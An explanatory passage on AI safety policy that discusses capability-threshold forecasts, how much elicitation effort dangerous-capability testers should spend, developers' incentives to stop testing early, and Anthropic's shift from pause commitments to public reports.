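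Anthropic has since used a forecast in place of a buffer. Under its current policy, one threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI to double the pace at which AI abilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared this threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. A margin is likewise meant to make a company act on an expected result. But a forecast works as a safeguard only if the company makes it honestly, and outsiders can't easily check the reasoning.

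### How hard should testers try?

Elicitation has no natural stopping point, because someone who has tried 1,000 prompts can always try another. One option is to stop when new attempts no longer raise the score, but a plateau is convincing only if prompts, repeated sampling, tools and fine-tuning have all stopped helping.

Anthropic's 2024 policy and the EU code instead base the amount of effort on what likely misusers could do. This is more sensible than a fixed budget, but it doesn't determine how much effort is enough. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, 1% of which is $500,000. Few criminals would spend that much on prompting a model, but a government easily could. Misusers can also copy one another's methods and keep trying for years, while a company may have only weeks to test.

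The opposite worry is that specialists with a large budget will get results that an ordinary criminal never could. Restricting a model because of such results would deprive people of a useful product for little benefit. This is a reasonable concern, and METR (2024) designed its example testing protocol partly to avoid being too conservative. Evaluators can address it by reporting separate scores for different users. In the worked example, the model might score 35% for somebody with an ordinary account and 55% for a team that can fine-tune it. The company should base its risk judgment on the score for the most capable people it is trying to stop.

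The difference between those people may not last, though, because prompts are easy to copy. Researchers had to measure the effect of "Let's think step by step", but anyone can type it. Fine-tuning is harder to copy if the developer controls access to the weights.

The developer also has a reason to stop looking for better elicitation early, because a low score makes the model easier to release. In many areas it has an equally strong reason to keep looking. Customers pay for models that write good code, and OpenAI's training added 26 points to GPT-4's performance as an agent. But hardly anyone will pay for a model that is better at making a toxic chemical, so the developer gains little from finding out how well its model could do it.

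At present, poor elicitation makes a release easier to justify. Outside testers can help if they have enough access, and so can publishing the effort behind each score. A policy could also make a release harder to justify after poor elicitation, by requiring a larger margin from developers that put less effort into it. For example, if a developer hasn't fine-tuned its model, its margin could have to include the largest gain that fine-tuning has produced on similar tests.

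The consequences of crossing a threshold affect the incentive too. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The 2026 policy replaces this with public reports and a promise to delay highly capable models in limited circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic says that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. The company now has less to lose by admitting that a model is dangerous, which may lead to more honest testing. But a threshold with a generous margin may no longer stop a release.
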